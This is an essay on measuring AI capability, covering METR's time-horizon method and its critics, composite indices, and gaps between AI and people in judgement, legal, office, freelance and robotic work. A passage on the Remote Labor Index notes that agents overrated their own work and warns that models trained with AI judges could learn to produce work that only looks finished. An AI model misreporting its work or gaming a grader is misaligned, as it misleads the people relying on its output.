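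Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the test-taker receives data in one format and examples of the same data in another, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a program that applies them. METR's procedure has four steps:

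1. Several professionals attempt the task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in 40, 50 and 88 minutes (invented figures), this would be the cube root of 40 × 50 × 88, or about 56 minutes.
2. The model attempts the task about eight times without human help, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR repeats this for all the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
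4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. With β at 0.6, a plausible value for such models, the curve puts o3's chance of success at 64% on the 56-minute task, 90% on a nine-minute task, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 22% on an eight-hour task. So o3 can fail at tasks shorter than 110 minutes, and its horizon doesn't measure how long it can work before it fails.

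### From one hour to 27

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour, up from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that it would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

It has since grown faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best model would reach a horizon of one working month around September 2027.

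Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. At the old rate of one every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about 7 hours.

The simple calculation gives 4.2 months rather than METR's 3.6 partly because it uses only two points, while METR fits a line through many models, each placed at its release date. The first point is also quite uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, at 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106. A trend that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours in November 2026 would pass through about 34 minutes in March 2025. That is within the range, so both rates are compatible with METR's estimate for that model.

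The two points also come from different tests, which can make a large difference. In its January revision, METR increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of existing models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

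The November update changed the tasks again. It added some that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed new tasks because the best models were passing nearly everything in the old set. But without scores for the same models on both sets, nobody can say how much of the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours comes from better models and how much from the change in tasks.

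In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the figure in November, measured with the new tasks, was 27 hours, close to her January forecast. Either progress slowed after March, or the March figure was too high, or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length.

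The March figure could easily have been too high or too low, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

### Whose hours are they?

A time horizon is only as reliable as the human completion times used to calculate it, and these are least reliable for the longest tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. The most quoted horizons therefore depend heavily on estimates, which is understandable because it is expensive to have several experienced engineers each spend days on the same task.

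Even measured task times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. A "ten-hour task" is therefore best read as one that takes a skilled newcomer ten hours, though it might take someone who already knows the code only one.

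METR also ignores the times of people who failed. In the original study, 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks succeeded, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones did. If one programmer finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after eight, the recorded time is four hours, although a typical programmer would probably need much longer. Leaving out failures makes tasks, and therefore the models' horizons, look shorter than they are.

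*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much these problems matter. Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

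If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias of this kind that the public data can't rule out. If so, their faster times would make the hard tasks look too short, and progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests.

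A 50% success rate is less damning than it sounds, because people succeeded in only 51% of their own attempts at the longer tasks. A model that fails half the time isn't necessarily less reliable than the people it is compared with. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, mentions a time horizon of about an hour and a half for METR's human testers. That doesn't make a model with a 27-hour horizon 18 times as good as a professional engineer, and Lewis rightly treats inferences of this kind as a mistake. Some of the people who failed may have run out of time or patience on a task they could have finished in their own jobs.

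### Half the time, or nearly always

Most employers want work that succeeds more than half the time. In the original study, horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the same ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% would give about eight minutes, but this is only an illustration because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

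The 80% horizon had doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207. Someone who needs high reliability will therefore see almost the same growth rate, but from a much shorter horizon. Making up a fivefold difference takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at the latest rate.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the chart misleads people about both the level and the speed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the same model is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

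Naam is right that work inside a company is messier than a test with an automatic scorer. Some of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as requested, which is one of the objections he has had to answer. An 80% horizon is sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon another five times shorter on the curve above. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. The internal figures also cover only a few recent months, so they are better evidence of lower performance in real work than of slow progress there.

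Kwa and colleagues had looked for the same problem on a small scale by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. METR's newer results on hard-to-score tasks also lag behind its results on checkable ones.

### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

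METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling of the time horizon counts as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

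One analysis found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 3-minute one. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

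Their version predicts results better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The chart therefore exaggerates progress during the period when the best models' horizons were growing through that range, roughly from GPT-4 onwards. It is less misleading about growth since March 2025, because the relationship is close to steady from 30 minutes up to about a day. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this isn't guaranteed to continue for longer tasks. A three-week task might be no harder for AI than a one-week task, or it might be far harder, and finding out will require collecting data.

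They also scored each model's general ability on these tasks without converting the score into human time. When rescaled to the same range, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may accurately show how well models do on METR's tasks, even where "hours" is the wrong unit.

In other fields, the time people need for a task may be a very poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos and for a broad range of paid work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats its horizons as summaries of one test that depend on the chosen human baseline and the kind of task, not as constants of a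 model.

### Lewis on scales without equal units

Lewis objects more generally that AI capability has no scale with equal units, which is needed to measure how fast it changes. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. With AI models, Lewis argues, people can often say which of two is better but not by how much.

Exam scores have the same problem. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. Although the score is an exact count of correct answers, we know only that students with more ability tend to get more marks, not how many more.

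Lewis thinks time horizons have the same problem, even though hours are a fixed unit, because the time people need for a task varies greatly with their ability. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take many times as long as an adult to work out an answer, and an adult many times as long as a doctoral student to solve an advanced problem. If human time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a steady improvement in ability will produce an exponential rise in time horizons. That exponential would come from how people do tasks, and wouldn't show whether AI progress itself is exponential.

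He supports this with METR's own data. The logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks it passes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points. The same results can therefore appear as a fairly steady rise in scores or as exponential growth in the number of hours.

Taking the hours literally also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the total gained in the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. Very few people would accept that AI advanced more in those two and a half months than in all the years before, but METR's measurements don't refute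 it.

Lewis thinks time horizons are only loosely connected to economic value, but takes seriously the argument that hours matter economically because employers pay for labour by the hour. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from about 20% slower work to about 20% faster.

### Combining many tests into one number

Another approach is to combine many tests into a single index. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses about 50 tests and 200 models. It assumes that

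score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Since models take overlapping sets of tests, this makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same one.

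The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale. This is harmless, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Lewis is more concerned about the curve. On the logistic curve, a model that scores 88% on a typical test is about three units ahead of one that scores 27%, but a different curve would give a different distance. Epoch's researchers tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, and it fitted the scores about as well, so the data don't show which distances are right.

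In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most people had the opposite impression. Epoch's researchers suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the index included too little data on the older models. Lewis argues that the index never measured how impressive a model is, so there was no reason to expect it to match people's impressions.

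A change in the tests can also look like a change in speed. The Epoch index and METR's horizons both seem to accelerate in 2024, but changes in their tests could explain both. Many new tests of reasoning appeared around then, at the same time as models trained to reason, and these tests separate models more sharply than older tests do. METR's set has a similar break between tasks of a few seconds and longer tasks with many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, it barely improves on a single step, but its chance of completing 100 steps in a row rises from 37% to 61%. Lewis admits that his evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would look much the same.

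The join has another odd effect. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter, because the better scores make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Estimates of recent acceleration vary widely with the scale used. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's own composite index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

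*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on code from the company's own codebase. The figures are for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The two estimates concern different companies, so both could be correct. Nobody knows how a unit of prediction error compares with a point on Anthropic's index, so the estimates don't show that OpenAI's progress has accelerated more than Anthropic's. Lewis compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

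Composite indices can rank the same models in different orders because models have different strengths. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 60 in writing, and model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 72.5, but if writing counts double, B leads by 73.3 to 70. The order can also change on a single test when the conditions change. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra is well behind Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness but slightly ahead with the providers' own harnesses.

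### Claims that don't depend on the scale

Suppose people score 80 on a test, and AI scored 20 last year and scores 40 now. If AI gains another 20 points a year, it will match people in two years. If its score doubles again, it will match them in one. Both forecasts use the same data and assume steady progress, but steady progress means adding the same number of points each year on an ordinary scale and multiplying by the same factor on a logarithmic one. On either scale, AI is behind people but closer than it was, and if it ever passes them, the date will be the same.

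| Claim | Depends on the scale? |
|---|---|
| AI passed a stated group of people on a stated task by a certain date | No |
| AI is closer to those people on that task than it was last year | No |
| The best model now succeeds at tasks that every model failed in 2025 | No |
| AI is further behind in one skill than in another | Usually |
| AI improved twice as much this year as last year | Yes |
| Progress is accelerating | Yes |
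| AI will match people in two years if progress stays steady | Yes |

Lewis allows that people can sometimes compare distances roughly without exact units. Few people doubt that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, it is safe to say that AI improved more between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 than between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, regardless of the gains in minutes. Acceleration on many unrelated scales would also be better evidence than acceleration on one, provided the scales didn't all change their tests at the same time.

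The doubling time can be understood without units of capability, as the number of months before models succeed half the time at tasks that take people twice as long. It describes a set of tasks, and the robustness check suggests that METR has measured it fairly well for software tasks in the range it has covered. Nguyen and Fithian suggest presenting the data another way, by choosing tasks of a fixed length, such as four hours, and plotting how often each new model succeeds at them. A reader can then see that models have become much better at four-hour tasks without deciding whether a doubling is a large or small step.

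None of this measures how fast the whole set of human advantages is shrinking, because METR's horizons cover mostly software tasks with checkable answers. A measure of the whole set would need weights that mean something outside the tests. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad choice, since money and unemployment have units that people care about. But they react slowly and change for many reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Early thermometers had a comparable problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently and so gave different readings between fixed points. Physicists eventually solved it with a theory of heat, but AI researchers don't yet have a comparable theory of capability.

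## Where do humans still do better, and are those gaps closing too?

People seem to keep a larger lead over AI outside the checkable software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, particularly on physical work and on work that somebody has to judge, such as deciding what to research next. These leads are slower and more expensive to measure, because experts have to grade the results or a robot has to carry out the task.

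### Judgement that a program can't mark

If a model proposes a research direction, it may take a year to find out whether the idea was any good, so reinforcement learning gives models much less practice at this than at writing code.

Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgement in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Yet recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need to use a design.

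Designing an evaluation means choosing an ability worth measuring, inventing tasks that require it, and foreseeing how a model might pass without having it. Experienced people often fail to foresee this, as happened with the 2011 pronoun test. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and most professional programmers would probably struggle to produce a design that METR wanted. So testing AI on this task compares it with a small group of specialists.

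The ratings show the direction of the change over the year but not its speed, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" isn't fixed. The staff may also have become stricter or more lenient as they read more proposals. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

In the other test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test appears to be Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of conceptual reasoning that METR (2026) had used in September to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

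In June, METR (2026) tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Automatically marked coding tasks don't test this skill, because someone has already decided what counts as success. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

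### What OpenAI found in its own work

OpenAI published figures in November on how well AI agents handle its researchers' actual tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training).

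OpenAI's models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier and more verifiable. But the results by task type don't divide simply into verifiable work and work that needs judgement. Inference code should be fairly easy to check, since engineers can measure its speed and whether its outputs are still right. Checking a training run can require judgement about whether an odd-looking result matters, yet the agents are much better at that than at inference code. Perhaps the coding tasks are harder because the new code has to fit into a large, unfamiliar system, which also slowed METR's contractors.

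Naam's comparison suggests how easy a real task must be for an agent to usually complete it. He extrapolates from METR's data to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. The horizons would then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

If an agent completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks but reaches 80% only on 12-minute tasks, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, these two figures would give a slope (β) of about 0.4, compared with a plausible 0.6 on METR's own tests. This calculation is rough because the figures may describe different models, but it suggests that agents often fail at short tasks for reasons other than length, such as a vague request or a fact that only a colleague would know.

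OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of work doesn't show how much worse the models would be at the tasks people have kept.

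### A growing chasm or a short delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think most evaluations of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify, where AI has improved fastest.

Kapoor and colleagues' own project, CRUX, has agents attempt open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the frontier agents' papers. This is good evidence that the agents couldn't do publishable research on their own, but one measurement can't show that a chasm is growing. The standard is also demanding, since leading machine learning conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, although many of those are presumably closer to acceptance than the agents' papers were. The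 team plans to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models, which would show whether the papers are improving.

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) disagrees about how much the difference matters. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly at it, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He concedes that AI might be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but thinks it is probably still improving fast at them.

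Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different gaps. Suppose people score 80 on two tests, one with checkable answers and one that is open-ended. In one year, AI goes from 50 to 90 on the first and from 20 to 40 on the second. The gap between AI's two scores has grown from 30 points to 50, but the gap between AI and people on the open-ended test has shrunk from 60 points to 40.

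Since scores on different tests have no common unit, it would be better to measure the chasm in time. If models match professionals at writing a certain kind of program in 2026, and at deciding which program to write in 2028, the delay is two years however the tasks are scored. If such delays became longer, the chasm would be growing. Todd's "couple of years" is the right kind of claim, but checking it requires open-ended tasks on which models have already caught up, and there aren't many of those yet.

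### Rating arguments

LMCA, created by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the researchers compare their scores. Todd finds that models have improved steadily and rapidly over the past three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

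If this is the test that METR used in November, then METR's finding that models fall short is compatible with the forecast for 2028, because the finding describes how well models perform and the forecast describes how fast they are improving. The forecast is a fairly modest extension of three years of data by about a year and a half. But it assumes that scores will keep rising in the same way as they approach the human level, and progress on the hardest arguments may be slower.

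It is less clear what it would mean for a model to match the experts. Philosophy has no answer key, so the test has to use the experts' opinions. Suppose each score an expert gives is the sum of a view all the experts share and a personal quirk, and that the two vary equally. Any two experts' scores would then have a correlation of 0.5. A model that had learned only the shared view would have a correlation of 0.71 with each expert, so it would predict an expert's scores better than another expert could. It might do this without ever detecting a flaw that all the experts had missed.

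Recognising a good argument is also easier than thinking of one. In another Redwood evaluation, which comes closer to testing the harder skill, models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. Todd reports similar results on this evaluation. It would be more impressive if a model produced an argument that changed the experts' minds.

### Research taste

People who doubt that AI will automate AI research often say that it lacks research taste, the ability to choose interesting problems, design good experiments and interpret the results. The TasteVal benchmark tests part of this. A model receives a goal, such as fine-tuning another model, and designs experiments to find out how to achieve it. A model with better taste designs more efficient experiments, so it needs less computation to reach the same performance.

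According to Todd, scores on this benchmark began to rise faster around the start of 2026, when AI research and development also began to accelerate. Better taste may have contributed to that acceleration, but companies were also releasing better models for many other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that it did.

TasteVal measures the quality of the work, which makes it better than most evidence on this subject. However, it sets the goal in advance and has a numerical result. A researcher with excellent taste might decide the goal isn't worth pursuing. Mythos 5's poor choices on METR's open-ended task were partly about what to measure, and a model could do very well on TasteVal without getting better at deciding what to measure.

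The benchmark also shows how a skill can become more verifiable. Research taste seemed impossible to score until someone found that part of it could be measured by how much computation it saves. Developers can now use similar tasks for training as well as testing. Each such success leaves less "unverifiable" work, but what remains looks harder for AI because the easier parts are gone.

### Legal work

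Law seems to require a lot of expert judgement. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for AI agents. According to Todd, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. His figures come from separate leaderboards, one labelled version 1, so a change in the benchmark could explain part of the rise.

An agent can also score zero and still have a lot of ability. Suppose a legal task has 50 requirements and an agent must meet all of them. If it meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 0.5% of tasks. At 96.4% per requirement it completes 16%, and at 99% it completes 61%. In this invented example, a modest improvement in the quality of the work raises the completion rate from nearly zero to 16%, and another modest improvement raises it much more.

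For a client, the completion rate may still be the better measure, since a contract with one missing clause can be worthless. But without lawyers' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is. Human lawyers miss things too, and few would satisfy every item on another lawyer's checklist for every task.

### Sales and preferences

Much of Todd's other evidence concerns whether people use AI or like its output. This is relevant because tools that do useless work tend to lose customers, but people also buy things because they are cheap or fashionable.

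| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| LMCA | Quality, by agreement with experts |
| Comments on research notes | Quality, by human grades |
| TasteVal | Quality, by computation saved |
| Harvey's legal tasks | Quality, by tasks completed |
| Spending on AI for law, up about threefold in 2026 | Adoption |
| About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated | Adoption |
| Ratings of AI creative writing | Preference between AI models |
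| A *New York Times* quiz on literary prose | Preference between AI and people |
| A hedge fund manager's change of mind | One person's testimony |

The books show why adoption is a poor measure of quality. Those that are more than a quarter AI-generated make up about 20% of titles but only about 10% of revenue, so on average each earns about 44% as much as one of the others. Readers may think they are worse, or they may be cheaper or lack a famous author. AI has also made books much quicker to write, so the AI-generated share of titles could grow enormously even if the quality of those books stayed the same.

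On Text Arena, people compare creative writing by different models, and the best models' ratings have improved steadily apart from a brief dip with Claude Opus 4.8. These ratings compare models only with one another, so they can't show how far any model is behind a good novelist. In the *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. But the passages were too short to test whether a writer can sustain a plot for 400 pages, and many people dislike McCarthy's writing, which may have affected the result.

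Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's output was mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance used to do in weeks or months. His testimony is more convincing than most because he has good reason to care whether the analysis is right. But he was describing one firm's experience, and there is no record of how many of the analyses were wrong.

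The four measures of quality support the claim that AI is improving at work that needs judgement. They don't show that it is improving as quickly there as it is at software, and the sales figures and preferences add little evidence on that.

### Office work compared with professionals' work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which.

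In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. If judges called 20% of pairs a tie, for example, it would score 60%. On these tasks, AI went from roughly level with professionals, or slightly behind, to clearly ahead in about six months.

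The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. It tests whether agents can complete freelance projects that clients commissioned, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good and would be acceptable to a paying client.

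When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The best result rose from 6 projects to 38 in under eight months. Anthropic has since released better models than Fable 5, so the rate in December 2026 is probably higher.

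The tests give such different results mainly because they cover different work. A GDPval task comes with the necessary files and requires something like a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce well. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate graphical software and notice what looks wrong. In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the rounded prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

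The length of the projects doesn't explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, so METR's time-horizon method doesn't work on this index. Current models may be unable to transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. OpenAI's internal figures also suggested that task length matters less outside METR's tests.

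Some of the improvement in the automation rate came from the harness. The newer models had access to over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. Fable 5 costs more to run, so it had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The figures therefore show that AI systems improved a great deal, but not how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

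Any projection of the trend again depends on the scale used. In another eight months, the automation rate would reach 29% if it gained as many percentage points as in the first eight. It would reach 58% if the odds of success grew by the same factor as they did then, and 100% if the rate itself grew by the same factor as it did then.

Human evaluators make the index expensive, so the researchers tried to replace them with an AI judge. They calibrated it on older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. It mostly ranked the models correctly but greatly overestimated the quality of the new ones' work.

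A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and current agents are bad at operating that kind of software. An AI judge may therefore miss the same faults as the AI worker. Using AI judges for training is risky because a model could learn to produce work that only looks finished. The problem was milder in OpenAI's GDPval, where the automatic grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

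Neither test requires the AI to call a client to clarify instructions, or persuade a colleague to approve a plan. Office workers spend much of their time on tasks like these, so a model that produced better documents than every professional could still be a poor replacement for them.

### Robots

Reported results vary most for physical work. The 2026 AI Index reports that robots have a 12% success rate on household tasks, which suggests a very large gap, since most adults can do nearly all of their own housework. But robots do much better at a few tasks their developers have prepared them for.

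In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. The company trained its model on the robots' own attempts and on corrections from people, which more than doubled the robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. In the same month Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds.

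Robots could achieve all this and still fail at most household tasks. The factory robot handled similar parts in the same place all day, while a robot in a home has to deal with whatever is on the floor. The companies also chose which tasks to attempt and which results to publish. The factory robot's record with sheet metal is therefore little evidence of how well it would clean an unfamiliar flat.

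Reliability is especially important for robots because they can't undo a broken plate, whereas a coding agent can often run tests, find its mistake and try again.

Robots can now learn from practice and are clearly improving, but it is hard to say how fast. Companies tend to test their own robots on their own tasks, and the results from November 2025 are a year old. A useful test would give successive robots the same chores in the same set of unfamiliar homes and record how often people had to step in.

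### Which of these gaps are narrowing?

The evidence varies considerably in quality. In the table, "narrowing" means that AI has moved closer to a human standard or completes more of the tasks. It does not imply that progress will continue at the same speed.

| Work | Latest level given here | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks in GDPval | At least as good as professionals in 83% of comparisons | AI is now ahead |
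| Freelance projects | 15.8% match professional work | Narrowing quickly |
| Legal agent tasks | About 16% completed | Narrowing, but no human baseline |
| Rating philosophical arguments | Below experts | Narrowing, with parity projected for 2028 |
| Designing experiments for a set goal | No single level | Improving faster since early 2026 |
| Designing AI evaluations | "Borderline above the bar" | Narrowing at an unknown speed |
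| Research tasks inside OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Narrowing more slowly than METR's trend predicts |
| Writing research papers unaided | Reviewers rejected them | Only one measurement |
| Household tasks for robots | 12% success | No comparable series |

None of these measurements shows a gap between humans and AI widening or even holding steady. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chasm between two kinds of AI performance, and that chasm could grow while both kinds get closer to the human level.

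People rarely build tests of abilities that AI shows no sign of having, because every model would score zero and the results couldn't be used to compare them. The measured gaps are therefore probably closing faster than the unmeasured ones. There is no good way to measure whether AI could raise a child, hold a divided team together, or tell which of two young scientists deserves ten years of funding. Some of these abilities take too long to judge. Researchers wouldn't know until 2031 whether a model from 2026 could run a company well for five years, and by then nobody would be using that model.

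## Does scaling close the gaps, or are new methods needed?

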